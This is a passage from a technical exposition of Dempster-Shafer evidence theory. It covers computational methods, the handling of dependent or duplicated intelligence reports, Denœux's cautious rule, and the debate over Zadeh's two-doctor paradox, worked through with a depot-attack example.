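Pichon and Denœux admit that the requirements in all these proofs are open to discussion, and the requirement to work subset by subset is harder to justify than the requirement to ignore an empty report. They also note that, strictly speaking, the proofs they review and their own apply only to the rule without normalisation, which leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set. The division by 1 − κ, the step critics attack most, therefore still has to be justified by the argument about impossible pairs of codes.

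### Larger frames

A hand-drawn table is enough for three groups, but the number of non-empty subsets, 2ⁿ − 1 for n answers, soon becomes unmanageable. Cleckner's 1985 program listed every subset and filled the computer's 320 kilobytes of memory at nine answers. Modern computers can handle more answers, but a frame of 30 has more than a billion subsets.

Pekka Orponen showed in 1990 that computing Dempster's rule is #P-complete, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Practical shortcuts either use special structure in the evidence or give an approximate answer.

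One way to save work is to use the **commonality** of each subset, which is the total mass on the subsets that contain it:

Q(X) = Σ m(Y), summing over all Y with X ⊆ Y.

Under Dempster's rule, commonalities simply multiply, apart from the division by 1 − κ at the end. The depot reports give these values.

| Subset | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {A} | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
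| {B} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| {C} | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.12 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| {A, C} | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| {B, C} | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Θ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

To get the masses back, the analyst uses

m(X) = Σ (−1)^(|Y|−|X|) Q(Y), summing over all Y with X ⊆ Y.

For {A, B} this gives 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.25, as before. On a frame of ten answers, a full multiplication table can need about a million products, while this method needs 1,023, plus some additions to convert the masses and then convert them back.

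For a single answer, commonality and plausibility are equal, so an analyst can check a program's output by hand. The plausibilities of A, B and C must be in the ratio 0.20 to 0.50 to 0.12. Commonalities also let the analyst withdraw a report. If source 3 turns out to have invented his story, the analyst divides the combined commonalities by those of report 3 and normalises again, without recombining the remaining reports.

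Barnett's method avoids listing the subsets, as long as each report is evidence for or against a single answer. In Cleckner's description, the analyst combines all the reports for an answer using the formula for agreeing witnesses, does the same with all the reports against it, and then combines the two totals. Once this is done for every answer, a set of formulas gives the beliefs for the whole frame. With this method, Cleckner could store a frame of 1,000 answers on the computer that had run out of memory at nine.

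The depot file happens to qualify, since with only three groups report 1 amounts to "not C".

Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe devised a method for answers that form a tree. In Cleckner's example, the enemy may attack, reinforce, defend, delay or withdraw. "Attack" and "reinforce" form one branch. "Delay" and "withdraw" form another, which joins "defend" in a larger branch. Evidence may bear on any branch or its negation, but "attack or defend" is not a branch, so no report can support exactly that pair. The method therefore tracks 16 of the 32 subsets, plus the whole frame.

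The method is approximate. Combining "not withdraw" with "defend, delay or withdraw" should give "defend or delay", but that set is not a branch, so the method assigns the mass back to the set of all three. Cleckner also notes that no mass remains on the negations at the end, so the analyst gets beliefs without proper plausibilities. In 1987 Shafer and Roger Logan published an efficient method that gives the exact result for such trees.

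When the evidence has no convenient structure, the analyst can simplify the mass assignments before combining them. In *A computationally efficient approximation of Dempster-Shafer theory*, Voorbraak (1988) replaces each assignment with a probability distribution, which needs one number per answer instead of one per subset of answers. He gets the distribution by rescaling the plausibilities of the single answers to sum to one. Because Dempster's rule multiplies these plausibilities, approximating before combining gives the same distribution as approximating afterwards. The analyst loses the record of how much mass was on pairs and larger sets, and so can no longer distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence.

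Another common simplification is to remove the smallest masses, and the result depends heavily on where that mass goes. In the depot result, the two smallest masses are 0.107 each, on {C} and Θ. If the analyst deletes both and rescales the rest, {B} has 0.68 and {A, B} has 0.32. The plausibility of C is then zero, and no later report can raise it. If she instead moves the 0.107 on {C} to Θ, the belief in C falls to zero but its plausibility stays at 0.214, and the plausibility of A rises from 0.357 to 0.464. This second result is vaguer than it should be, but later evidence can still correct it.

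A computer can also estimate the answer by sampling, much as Tammet and colleagues did. In each round it draws which sources are reliable, discards the round if their reports contradict each other, and otherwise records the answers that remain possible. This avoids listing the subsets, and in most runs 10,000 retained rounds put each belief within about 0.01 of its exact value. The computer would keep 56 of every 100 rounds for the depot reports, but only one in 1,000 if κ were 0.999.

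## Checking that reports do not repeat one another

Dempster's rule does not detect duplicates, so entering report 2 twice raises the belief in B from 0.6 to 0.84. Entering it ten times raises the belief to

1 − 0.4¹⁰ = 0.9999.

The source has provided no new information in either case. Repeating a report also weakens the reports that disagree with it. In the full depot file, one duplicate of report 2 raises the belief in B from 0.54 to 0.80 and lowers the plausibility of C from 0.21 to 0.09, although no new information discredits report 3.

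### One informant, many reports

An informant may tell the same story to two intelligence services. Each gives him its own code name and passes the story to the same allied service, where an analyst receives two reports that seem to come from different people. The code names protect the informant, but they also keep the analyst from seeing that he is the source of both.

In the best-known case, an Iraqi asylum seeker code-named Curveball told Germany's foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In 2005 a US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that American agencies had relied almost entirely on this one man when they concluded that the factories existed. He later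 admitted making the story up.

Nobody had combined those reports with Dempster's rule, but doing so would have made matters worse. If 100 reports each assign a mass of only 0.05 to the same claim and are entered as distinct, the combined belief in that claim is 0.994.

### What "distinct" means

Shafer required in his 1976 book that the assignments come from "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Distinct reports can describe the same event and agree about it, but the reasons why one might be wrong should have no bearing on whether another is wrong. In Shafer's account of his Kansas house, the items of evidence may interact, but only through the answers in the frame. "A or B" and "not A" interact in this way because together they imply B. Two reports that depend on the same misread number plate interact outside the frame.

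Dempster found it hard to say what independence of sources means in practice. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies* (Denœux, 2007) cites Dempster's two examples. Non-overlapping random samples from a population are clearly distinct, but the opinions of people with "overlapping experiences" are not.

In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, Daniel imagines two military experts watching an aircraft from the same hotel terrace. Their beliefs are highly dependent because the experts share a viewpoint, a method and probably their training. If one of them instead watches a radar screen in a windowless room several kilometres away, it is reasonable to treat their beliefs as independent.

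Reports can be independent even when their numbers are identical. Daniel answers a reviewer who thought otherwise with the example of the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. A forecast from the day before, a postcard sent from the town and a press photograph may all indicate sunshine and may lead to the same masses, but they are three separate pieces of evidence.

### A judgement without a test

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in *Statistical evidence and belief functions* that Shafer's theory gives no way to decide whether items of evidence are distinct. Shafer's evidence about his house included stubs of old rafters in the attic and his neighbour's story about the quarry office. Seidenfeld asked how anyone could know that the two were independent and, if they were not, how to reformulate them so that Dempster's rule applied.

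He also showed how easily a single body of data can be mistaken for several. Someone who has tossed a bent coin many times can report the share of heads in all the tosses, in the first half, in every third toss, and so on. Each summary gives a somewhat different assignment, and combining them all makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. In the depot example, the same mistake would be to enter "B carries out most night raids", "B carries out most raids on depots" and "B carried out most raids this year" as three reports when all three come from one list of 20 raids.

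Seidenfeld argued that a Bayesian at least has the machinery to decide whether data are independent. Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning rests on the same kind of judgement, and that "the machinery does not tell us whether to make the judgement." To change the probability of A to P(A and B)/P(B) after learning that B happened, a person must judge that the way the news arrived has no bearing on A. The prisoner who asked the jailer for a name made this judgement, and it was wrong.

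This answers only half of the criticism. Shafer is right that a Bayesian's joint probabilities also come from somebody's judgement, but a Bayesian who judges two reports to be dependent can include that judgement in the joint probabilities. If report 4 is a copy of report 2, its probability given report 2 is 1 whoever attacked the depot, so adding report 4 does not change the result. Dempster's rule has no input for dependence, so the analyst has to deal with it before using the rule.

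Shafer called the independence of his five items of evidence "merely a judgment." He did not claim to have a test for it, and he accepted that someone else might suspect a common flaw. For example, he had concluded that the concrete section of the house was the older one from the weak footing under the oak floor, and separately from the stubs in the attic. Both conclusions could be wrong if he misunderstood how people build houses.

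### Tracing each report to its origin

The analyst should therefore first ask who saw or heard the event, from where, and through whom the account reached her. If two reports go back to the same observation by the same person, she should keep the one closest to the observer and remove the other. If a service won't name its source, she can still ask whether its source is the same person as another service's.

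The wording of reports can also help reveal copying. Two honest witnesses will often agree on what is true, so agreement on the facts is weak evidence of copying. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong name for a village, is much stronger evidence.

Sometimes the question stays open. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that report 4, which names B with a mass of 0.5, merely repeats report 2. The belief in B from the two reports is 0.6 if it does and 0.8 if they are distinct. Weighting the two cases equally gives

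0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

This simple average works because the two reports do not contradict each other. If they did, the analyst would also have to consider that the contradiction is evidence against copying.

### Regrouping the evidence

Reports can share some of their uncertainty without being copies of one another. In *The problem of dependent evidence*, written in 1984, Shafer (2016) uses an example to show how an analyst can regroup dependent items of evidence into independent ones.

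The idea can be applied to the two guards at different gates who both say "A or B". Their combined belief of 0.91 is right only if their sources of doubt are all independent. If both guards recognised the same type of truck, each report depends on the guard having identified the truck correctly, with probability 0.875, and on that type of truck pointing to A or B, with probability 0.8. The product is 0.7 for each guard, but the doubt about what the truck indicates is common to both.

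The analyst can replace the two reports with three items.

| Item | Supports | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First guard's sighting | the attackers used this type of truck | 0.875 |
| Second guard's sighting | the attackers used this type of truck | 0.875 |
| Knowledge of who owns such trucks | if they used this type, it was A or B | 0.8 |

These items need a larger frame that pairs each group with "this type of truck" or "another type". The two sightings give a belief of 1 − 0.125² = 0.984 that the attackers used this type, so the belief in "A or B" is 0.984 × 0.8 = 0.79. Reports from more guards could not raise it above 0.8. The analyst would gain more by checking whether C has access to such trucks. If that raised the 0.8 to 0.95, the belief in "A or B" would be 0.94.

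Daniel discusses a similar case, in which several sensors measure one characteristic of a product. He considers the resulting beliefs fully dependent, even if no sensor influences another, because they all represent the same evidence. That seems too strict if the sensors can fail separately, because a second sensor then reduces the doubt about the measurement, as the second guard does about the truck. It does not reduce the doubt about what the measurement implies.

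Regrouping can also mean joining items. In another of Seidenfeld's examples, the question is whether the errors of two instruments are correlated. The errors of one instrument alone reveal nothing about this, so each set gives a vacuous assignment, and so does their combination by Dempster's rule. Yet the paired errors may settle the question. Likewise, the phone records of a known member of B and of the depot's night watchman may each look innocent, but together they show that the two men called each other an hour before the attack. The analyst should enter such records as one item. According to *The problem of dependency*, the standard view is that dependent evidence is redundant and leads to overconfidence. Seidenfeld's instruments are an exception, because treating their errors separately loses information.

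### The cautious rule

An analyst who can neither trace the reports nor regroup them can use Denœux's **cautious rule**, which does not assume that the reports are distinct. It works with a **weight**, w, for each subset smaller than Θ. For a simple support with mass s, the weight is 1 − s, the doubt that remains. Strong evidence therefore has a low weight, and a weight of 1 means no support. (Shafer's "weight of evidence" is the negative logarithm of this number and goes the other way.)

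Reports 2 and 4 assign masses of 0.6 and 0.5 to {B}, so their weights on {B} are 0.4 and 0.5. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights, and the cautious rule takes the smaller one.

| Rule | Combined weight on {B} | Belief in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster's rule | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cautious rule | min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4 | 0.6 |

Under the cautious rule, the weaker report adds nothing, and entering the same report ten times still gives 0.6. Denœux derives the minimum from two requirements. The combined assignment must commit at least as much belief as each report does, so no weight may be higher than in either report. Of the assignments that do this, the analyst should choose the one that commits the least belief.

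The rule is more useful when the reports arrive already combined. Suppose one service has combined the guard's report with report 2, and another has combined the same guard's report with report 3. Each sends the analyst only its final masses. She can recover the weights from the commonalities, Q, with the formula

ln w(X) = −Σ (−1)^(|Y|−|X|) ln Q(Y), summing over all Y with X ⊆ Y.

The first service's masses are 0.6 on {B}, 0.28 on {A, B} and 0.12 on Θ. This gives Q({A, B}) = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.4 and Q(Θ) = 0.12, so w({A, B}) = 0.12/0.4 = 0.3. That is the weight of the guard's original report, and the same calculation recovers it from the second service's masses.

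| Subset | First service | Second service | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {A, B} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| {B} | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {C} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Finally, the analyst turns each combined weight back into a simple support and combines these with Dempster's rule. Taking the minimum of the weights gives the same result as combining the three original reports, with a plausibility of 0.21 for C. Multiplying the weights counts the guard twice and lowers that plausibility to 0.07. To use the minimum, the analyst does not need to know that the services shared a source, and she can combine the assignments in any order or grouping.

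### Where the cautious rule fails

Every assignment must leave some mass on the whole frame, because otherwise the formula for the weights breaks down. Denœux considers this a mild restriction, since hardly any evidence is conclusive, and even a coin is never perfectly balanced. An analyst can satisfy the restriction by discounting each report very slightly, but the size of the discount can then decide the result. Suppose one source gives 0.6 to B and 0.4 to A, and another gives 0.3 to B and 0.7 to A. If the analyst discounts the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.001, the second has the lower weight on both answers, so the cautious rule returns the second source's assignment. Swapping the two discounts returns the first source's assignment instead.

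The rule can also create belief that no report supports. Suppose a single source puts 0.3 on {A, B}, 0.5 on {B, C} and 0.2 on Θ. Combining separate reports of "A or B" and "B or C" would put some mass on {B}, but this source puts none there. The formula cancels that mass by giving {B} a weight of 1.75, since a weight above 1 counts against believing in B. Suppose the analyst then adds a vacuous report, whose weights are all 1. The rule takes the smaller weight for {B}, which is now 1, so the cancellation disappears and B gets a belief of 0.43. In one of Denœux's examples with this source, the conflict is 0.61 under the cautious rule and 0.27 under the ordinary multiplication of masses. He notes that assignments from experts seldom have weights above 1, and simple support never does.

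The cautious rule does not correct for repetition if the wording has changed. If a commander shortens the guard's "A or B" to "B", the two versions support different subsets, so there is no shared weight to reduce. The rule then gives the same result as Dempster's rule and counts the guard's report twice.

Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes another rule for doubtful cases. Of all the ways the sources' reliabilities could be related, the rule keeps those that give the least conflict, then selects the least specific result. For reports 2 and 4 it also gives 0.6. For reports 2 and 3, which name different groups, it lowers the conflict from 0.30 to 0.10, whereas the cautious rule leaves it at 0.30. But the result of Cattaneo's rule can depend on how the analyst groups the reports.

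The main drawback of the cautious rule is that it discards real corroboration. If ten informants who don't know one another each report B with a mass of 0.6, the belief in B stays at 0.6. Denœux describes a family of rules that includes intermediate ways of combining the weights, and suggests choosing among them by their performance on past examples. An analyst with a few dozen old reports has too little data for that, but she can still calculate the result under both rules. If 0.6 and 0.8 would lead to the same decision, she doesn't need to settle whether the reports are independent. If they would lead to different decisions, it is worth asking the services about their sources.

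## When Dempster's rule gives a startling answer

Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, questioned Dempster's rule in a 1979 memo. His example of two doctors who disagree has been central to the dispute ever since. In 1984, AAAI, an association of artificial intelligence researchers, published his review of Shafer's book in its magazine.

### Two doctors and a tumour

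Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour.

| | Doctor 2: concussion, 0.99 | Doctor 2: tumour, 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor 1: meningitis, 0.99 | ∅, 0.9801 | ∅, 0.0099 |
| Doctor 1: tumour, 0.01 | ∅, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

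Three of the four products fall on the empty set, so κ = 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The remaining product is 0.0001, and dividing it by 1 − κ gives the tumour a mass of 1, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

The same thing could happen with the depot if one informant put 0.99 on A and 0.01 on C, and another put 0.99 on B and 0.01 on C. Dempster's rule would then give C a belief of 1 and A and B a plausibility of 0. A commander who saw only the result might retaliate against the one group that both informants had almost cleared.

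### Zadeh's argument

The objection can be set out in four steps.

1. Both sources consider C very unlikely, and they disagree about everything else.
2. Evidence like this cannot justify certainty that C did it.
3. Dempster's rule reaches that certainty because it divides by 1 − κ, and the final masses keep no trace of the 0.9999 it discarded.
4. The rule is therefore unsafe wherever sources may conflict this badly.

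In his 1984 review, Zadeh compared normalisation to a defence minister's asking experts about a submarine and then ignoring those who say there is none in territorial waters. Suppose eight of ten experts say there is none, and one of the other two is certain that the submarine is near the harbour. Ignoring the eight raises the average certainty that it is near the harbour from 1/10 to 1/2. That would be reasonable if the minister already knew there was a submarine in territorial waters, but otherwise it discards the most important information, which is that eight of the ten experts say there is none.

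The third step is correct and matters in practice. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, trained image classifiers that combine three assessments of each picture. For the 10% of pictures that people disagreed about most, the version using Dempster's rule left an average mass of only 0.005 on the whole frame, while a version that moves the conflicting mass to the frame left 0.044. Dempster's version ranked the pictures by ambiguity almost as well, so it kept some trace of the disagreement, but the size of that trace was misleading.

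Zadeh also proposed a test for whether an analyst may combine two sources. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) describes the theory in terms of database tables. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), a paper from a 1986 workshop, describes a hypothetical table with one row per individual and one column per source. Each cell contains a set of possible values, and a source's mass on a set is the share of rows in which the set appears in that source's column. The sources pass only if there is a table that matches both sets of masses and in which the two cells in every row overlap.

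The doctors' reports fail the test because 99% of the rows would have "meningitis" in the first column, which overlaps nothing in the second doctor's column. But depot reports 2 and 3 fail as well. One column has "B" in 60% of its rows and the other has "C" in 50%, so at least 10% of the rows must contain both. Any two reports that name different groups will fail if the masses on those groups add up to more than 1. An analyst whose sources often disagree would have to set aside many of their reports.

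Yen (2013) replies in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the test treats both columns as descriptions of one population. He reads each assignment as describing only the cases in which that evidence is present. For example, one source might give the ages of a firm's accountants and another the ages of its employees in California. The combined assignment describes the firm's accountants in California, who may be few and unlike most people in either group. Yen proves that, on this reading, a table without contradictions exists whenever Dempster's rule gives an answer.

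His reading also makes the tumour diagnosis less surprising. Suppose that 99% of patients with a certain rash have meningitis, 1% have a tumour and none have concussion. Suppose also that 99% of patients with a certain kind of dizziness have concussion, 1% have a tumour and none have meningitis. A patient with both symptoms must have a tumour, however rare such patients are.

### What the two zeros imply

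The first doctor put no mass on concussion or on any set containing it, which gives concussion a plausibility of 0. The second doctor did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour is possible. Defenders of the rule conclude that the answer is startling because the inputs are startling, since each doctor declared the other's diagnosis impossible.

Their explanation can be tested by removing the zeros. In the depot version, suppose the first informant puts 0.98 on A, 0.01 on B and 0.01 on C, and the second puts 0.01 on A, 0.98 on B and 0.01 on C. The products are 0.0098 for A, 0.0098 for B and 0.0001 for C. After rescaling, A and B have 0.497 each and C has 0.005. The conflict is still 0.98, but the result is what most people would expect.

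The analyst can also keep the zeros and doubt the informants. The next table shows the results of discounting both informants' reports by the same α and then applying Dempster's rule.

| Doubt about each informant (α) | Plausibility of A (same for B) | Plausibility of C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

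The heavy discount in the last row raises the plausibility of C again, but the belief in C is then only 0.009.

The three groups have equal support when the doubt about each informant is about 1 in 10,000. If both informants are reliable, C can be guilty only through a coincidence with probability 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 1 in 10,000. When an informant is more likely than that to be wrong, a bad informant is the better explanation for the contradiction. Few human sources are reliable 9,999 times out of 10,000, so an analyst who discounts honestly will hardly ever get Zadeh's result.

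### Ordinary probabilities do the same

Both doctors' assignments are ordinary probability distributions, so Dempster's rule multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the results. A Bayesian who multiplied them would also be certain of the tumour. In a mailing-list message titled *Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Haenni (1999) was puzzled that Bayesians still asked for a justification of Dempster's rule, since he saw their approach as a special case of belief functions.

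But multiplying probabilities is correct only under certain conditions. Tammet and colleagues list them for yes-or-no questions: both reports must be well calibrated, start from the same prior, and use evidence that is independent given the true answer. If the prior is not 50/50, the calculation must also divide it out once, because both reports include it.

This can make even the result that looked sensible wrong. Suppose each informant gave C 0.01 only because C carries out 1% of raids, while A and B carry out 49.5% each. Dividing each product by the group's share of raids gives 0.0098/0.495 = 0.0198 for A and for B, and 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 for C. After rescaling, C has 0.20, about forty times the earlier figure, because the plain product counted C's rarity twice.

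### Haenni's versions and the reply

In 2005, Haenni defended the rule against Zadeh's criticism. Dezert and Smarandache, who developed a rival theory, describe in *DSmT* two ways Haenni changed the example.

In the first, a patient may have more than one disease. "Meningitis" and "concussion" are then compatible, so no mass falls on the empty set. With Zadeh's numbers, the belief that the patient has both is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, and the belief that there is a tumour, alone or with another disease, is 0.02. For the depot, the equivalent would be a joint raid by A and B, which the analyst's frame excludes.

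In the second, he discounts each doctor by 20%, as in the last row of the table above.

Dezert and Smarandache object that Haenni solved a different problem, since Zadeh assumed exclusive diseases and fully reliable doctors. If overlapping diseases are the trouble, they suggest asking instead whether a whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by three, since these cases cannot overlap. They also ask why the discount should be 20% rather than 15% or 22%.

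They are right that an analyst needs a reason for choosing α. But any α from 0.001 to 0.2 puts A and B well ahead of C, so the choice between 15% and 22% does not affect the ranking. The whole-number example does not help them much either, because if two completely reliable sources each exclude a different remainder, the third remainder is the correct answer.

Dezert and Smarandache also argue that reliable sources can conflict. For example, a mathematics professor may call a student very good while an English professor calls the same student very bad. That is true, but the professors are answering different questions, and an analyst who enters both answers on one frame has set up the frame incorrectly.

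They also complain that the result is the same whatever the small masses are. In Zadeh's example, the tumour gets mass 1 even if each doctor gives it 0.5. In that case, though, the first doctor is evenly split between meningitis and a tumour, and the second between concussion and a tumour. A tumour is the only disease that both allow, so the conclusion no longer seems odd.

The problem also arises when the masses are not ordinary probabilities. In an example that Dezert put to Haenni at a conference in Philadelphia, one source gives 0.99 to A and 0.01 to "C or D", while the other gives 0.99 to B and 0.01 to "C or D". The rule gives "C or D" a mass of 1. According to Dezert and Smarandache, Haenni replied that the sources had between them excluded A and B. His defence works equally well for both kinds of example, but only if the analyst takes the zeros literally.

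### How sharp a jump is acceptable

The critics have a stronger case when they object to the size of the jump. Few people can state a degree of belief to within 0.01, so an informant who puts 0 on B and one who puts 0.001 on B would be hard to tell apart in an interview. Yet replacing both informants' zeros with 0.001 reduces the mass on C from 1 to about 0.05.

Removing the zeros does not completely fix this. Suppose one informant puts 0.9999 on A, another puts 0.9999 on B, and both leave the rest on the whole frame. The combined beliefs in A and B are 0.5 each. If the second informant puts 0.999 on B instead, the belief in A rises to 0.91 and the belief in B falls to 0.09.

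Sulc calculated how sensitive the combined masses can be to the input masses in examples of this form. At κ = 0.25, a small change in one input mass changes an output mass by up to 1.33 times as much. At κ = 0.9998, the factor is 4,999. This sensitivity makes networks hard to train in his work, and it also means that when κ is close to 1, a small error in an analyst's rough judgement can greatly change the result.

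Shafer's weight of evidence partly justifies such a result. By this measure, the step from 0.999 to 0.9999 takes as much evidence as the step from 0 to 0.9, so a large change in the result is appropriate if the analyst really has that evidence. But this justification holds only if the analyst can tell a doubt of 1 in 1,000 from a doubt of 1 in 10,000. Such figures may be available for a well-tested sensor. For a human source they would be guesses, and the result would depend almost entirely on them.

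### When no answer is left

If the second informant moved his last 0.01 from C to B, the two informants would have no answer in common. Then κ = 1, and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. This small change in one source's masses would replace certainty about C with no result.

Total conflict can also appear when every pair of sources agrees on something. The following masses come from Dezert and Smarandache.

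| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Source 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Source 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Combining the first two sources makes A certain, combining the first and third makes C certain, and combining the second and third makes B certain. An analyst who starts with any two of the sources could therefore report one culprit with complete confidence, then have no answer after adding the third, because combining all three leaves no mass to rescale.

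Yen thinks the rule correctly gives no answer here, because totally conflicting sources are inconsistent and nobody should combine them. At least one of them must be wrong, and arithmetic cannot show which. Multiplying probabilities fails in the same way. Tammet and colleagues point out that a program that returns 1/2 in this case uses its own convention rather than the rule.

The rule's weakness is that it stops only when κ is exactly 1 and still gives a confident answer at 0.9999. Software may not stop even when κ is 1. To keep his networks trainable, Sulc did not let 1 − κ fall below 0.00000001 when using Dempster's rule, and he notes that this limit has no meaning in terms of belief. An analyst should check whether her program does something similar before trusting its output near total conflict.

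### A second source that changes nothing

Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, constructed a family of examples in which the amount of conflict makes no difference to the combined result. In one, source 1 puts a mass of 0.1 on {A} and 0.9 on {A, B}, and source 2 puts most of its mass on {C}.

| | Source 2: {A, B}, 0.1 | Source 2: {C}, 0.8 | Source 2: Θ, 0.1 |
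| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source 1: {A}, 0.1 | {A}, 0.01 | ∅, 0.08 | {A}, 0.01 |
| Source 1: {A, B}, 0.9 | {A, B}, 0.09 | ∅, 0.72 | {A, B}, 0.09 |

The conflict κ is 0.8. The surviving masses are 0.02 on {A} and 0.18 on {A, B}, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.9, the same masses source 1 assigned. If source 2 instead puts 0.5 on {A, B}, 0.1 on {C} and 0.4 on Θ, the conflict is only 0.1 but the result is the same. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of source 1. Their example shows that refusing to use the rule when κ is high is not a sufficient safeguard, because source 2 can also have no effect on the result when κ is low.

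The reply is that source 1 has ruled out C completely, and source 2 gives no evidence about whether A or B is more likely. Once C is excluded, source 2's evidence amounts to "A or B", which source 1 had already established.

Tchamova and Dezert reject this reply. They argue that source 1 has only partial knowledge, so its exclusion of C should hold only relative to that knowledge. Treating the exclusion as absolute truth and adjusting source 2 to fit it is unfair to source 2, which they assumed to be equally reliable.

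They have a point about real sources, but it is an objection to the masses they chose. A source with partial knowledge should leave some mass on the whole frame, and source 1 leaves none. If the analyst discounts both sources by 0.1, the belief in C is 0.20 and source 2 affects the result again. Equally reliable sources can also differ in influence, because a witness who can exclude a suspect contributes more than an equally honest witness who cannot.

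The example still shows a danger. Source 2 put 0.8 on C, which is a strong reason to ask how source 1 could be so sure, but nothing in the combined masses would prompt the analyst to ask.

### An electrical experiment

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han try to settle the matter with a physical experiment. Their circuit has a 6-volt battery, two branches and three lights, labelled A, B and C. They ask which light shines most strongly. They use a version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and represent each mass as a light's share of the current.

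| | Light A | Light B | Light C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First branch on | 32.5 mA | 0 | 3.6 mA |
| Second branch on | 0 | 32.5 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Both branches on | 32.5 mA | 32.5 mA | 6.9 mA |
| Share with both on | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Dempster's rule would make C certain, although C is the dimmest light. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule does not match the natural process of fusion. The figures for both branches come from a circuit simulation program.

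The experiment does not test the rule's intended use, because a share of current is not a degree of belief about which light is brightest. With only the first branch on, light A is certainly the brightest, so the mass on A should be 1 instead of 0.9. More seriously, each branch changes the lights, whereas an informant's report does not change who attacked the depot. Currents from two branches add up, so the result was bound to resemble an average. Dezert and colleagues themselves note the match with averaging, and they place the theory's validity for subjective beliefs outside the experiment's scope.

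*On the mathematical theory of evidence and Dempster's rule of combination* argues that applying the rule directly to the sources' original masses is inconsistent with probability theory, but that combining the sources differently can reconcile the two.

According to Tammet and colleagues, averaging is correct when exactly one of several reports applies and nobody knows which. If one of Zadeh's doctors had looked at another patient's scan, and nobody knew which doctor, the right answer would be 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. Dempster's rule assumes that neither doctor has made a mistake, but many people who find Zadeh's result absurd probably assume that one has, because the doctors contradict each other.

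### An answer from possibility theory

Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, claim that possibility theory removes the problem. The theory gives each answer a grade from 0 to 1 for how possible it is. A set of answers gets the grade of its most possible member, and the whole frame must have grade 1. Bychkova and colleagues combine two sources by taking the lower grade for each answer. They report that meningitis and concussion both end up fully possible and the tumour barely possible.

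The paper's own rule, which takes the lower of two grades, does not give that result. Elsewhere in the paper, each doctor's rejected disease has a grade of 0, and the lower of 0 and 1 is 0.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Lower grade | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meningitis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concussion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The tumour is the only diagnosis left, as it was under Dempster's rule. The frame now has a grade of 0.01, and raising it to the required 1 makes the tumour the only possible diagnosis. The reported figures come from taking the higher grade, which amounts to assuming that at least one doctor is right.

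A second calculation in the same paper gives each doctor's preferred disease a grade of 0.99. No disease reaches grade 1, so this breaks the requirement that the frame have grade 1. Here Bychkova and colleagues list the two opinions side by side and recommend further tests instead of combining the opinions. This is sensible medical advice, but a user of Dempster-Shafer theory could do the same on seeing that κ = 0.9999.

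### What each side has shown

Critics have shown that nobody should act on the output of Dempster's rule alone. The rule can give the same certainty about C whether two informants are both sure of C or nearly contradict each other. When the conflict is extreme, differences too small for anyone to judge can decide the result.

Defenders of Dempster's rule have established that the startling answers follow from the masses entered, and that multiplying ordinary probabilities with the same zeros also produces them. They have not shown that people who enter a zero mean to rule the possibility out. Zadeh's first doctor, for example, may have given concussion a zero without having considered it.

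To check for both problems, an analyst should first look for any answer that has a plausibility of 0 in a single report, and ask whether the source has grounds to exclude it. This check would catch the Tchamova–Dezert example at any level of conflict. She should then repeat the calculation with an extra discount of 0.01 on every report. For the two informants who named A and B, this lowers the plausibility of C from 1 to 0.02, so the original result depended on a certainty that neither informant could have had. For the three depot reports, it lowers the belief in B only from 0.536 to 0.529.

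## Finding out why reports conflict

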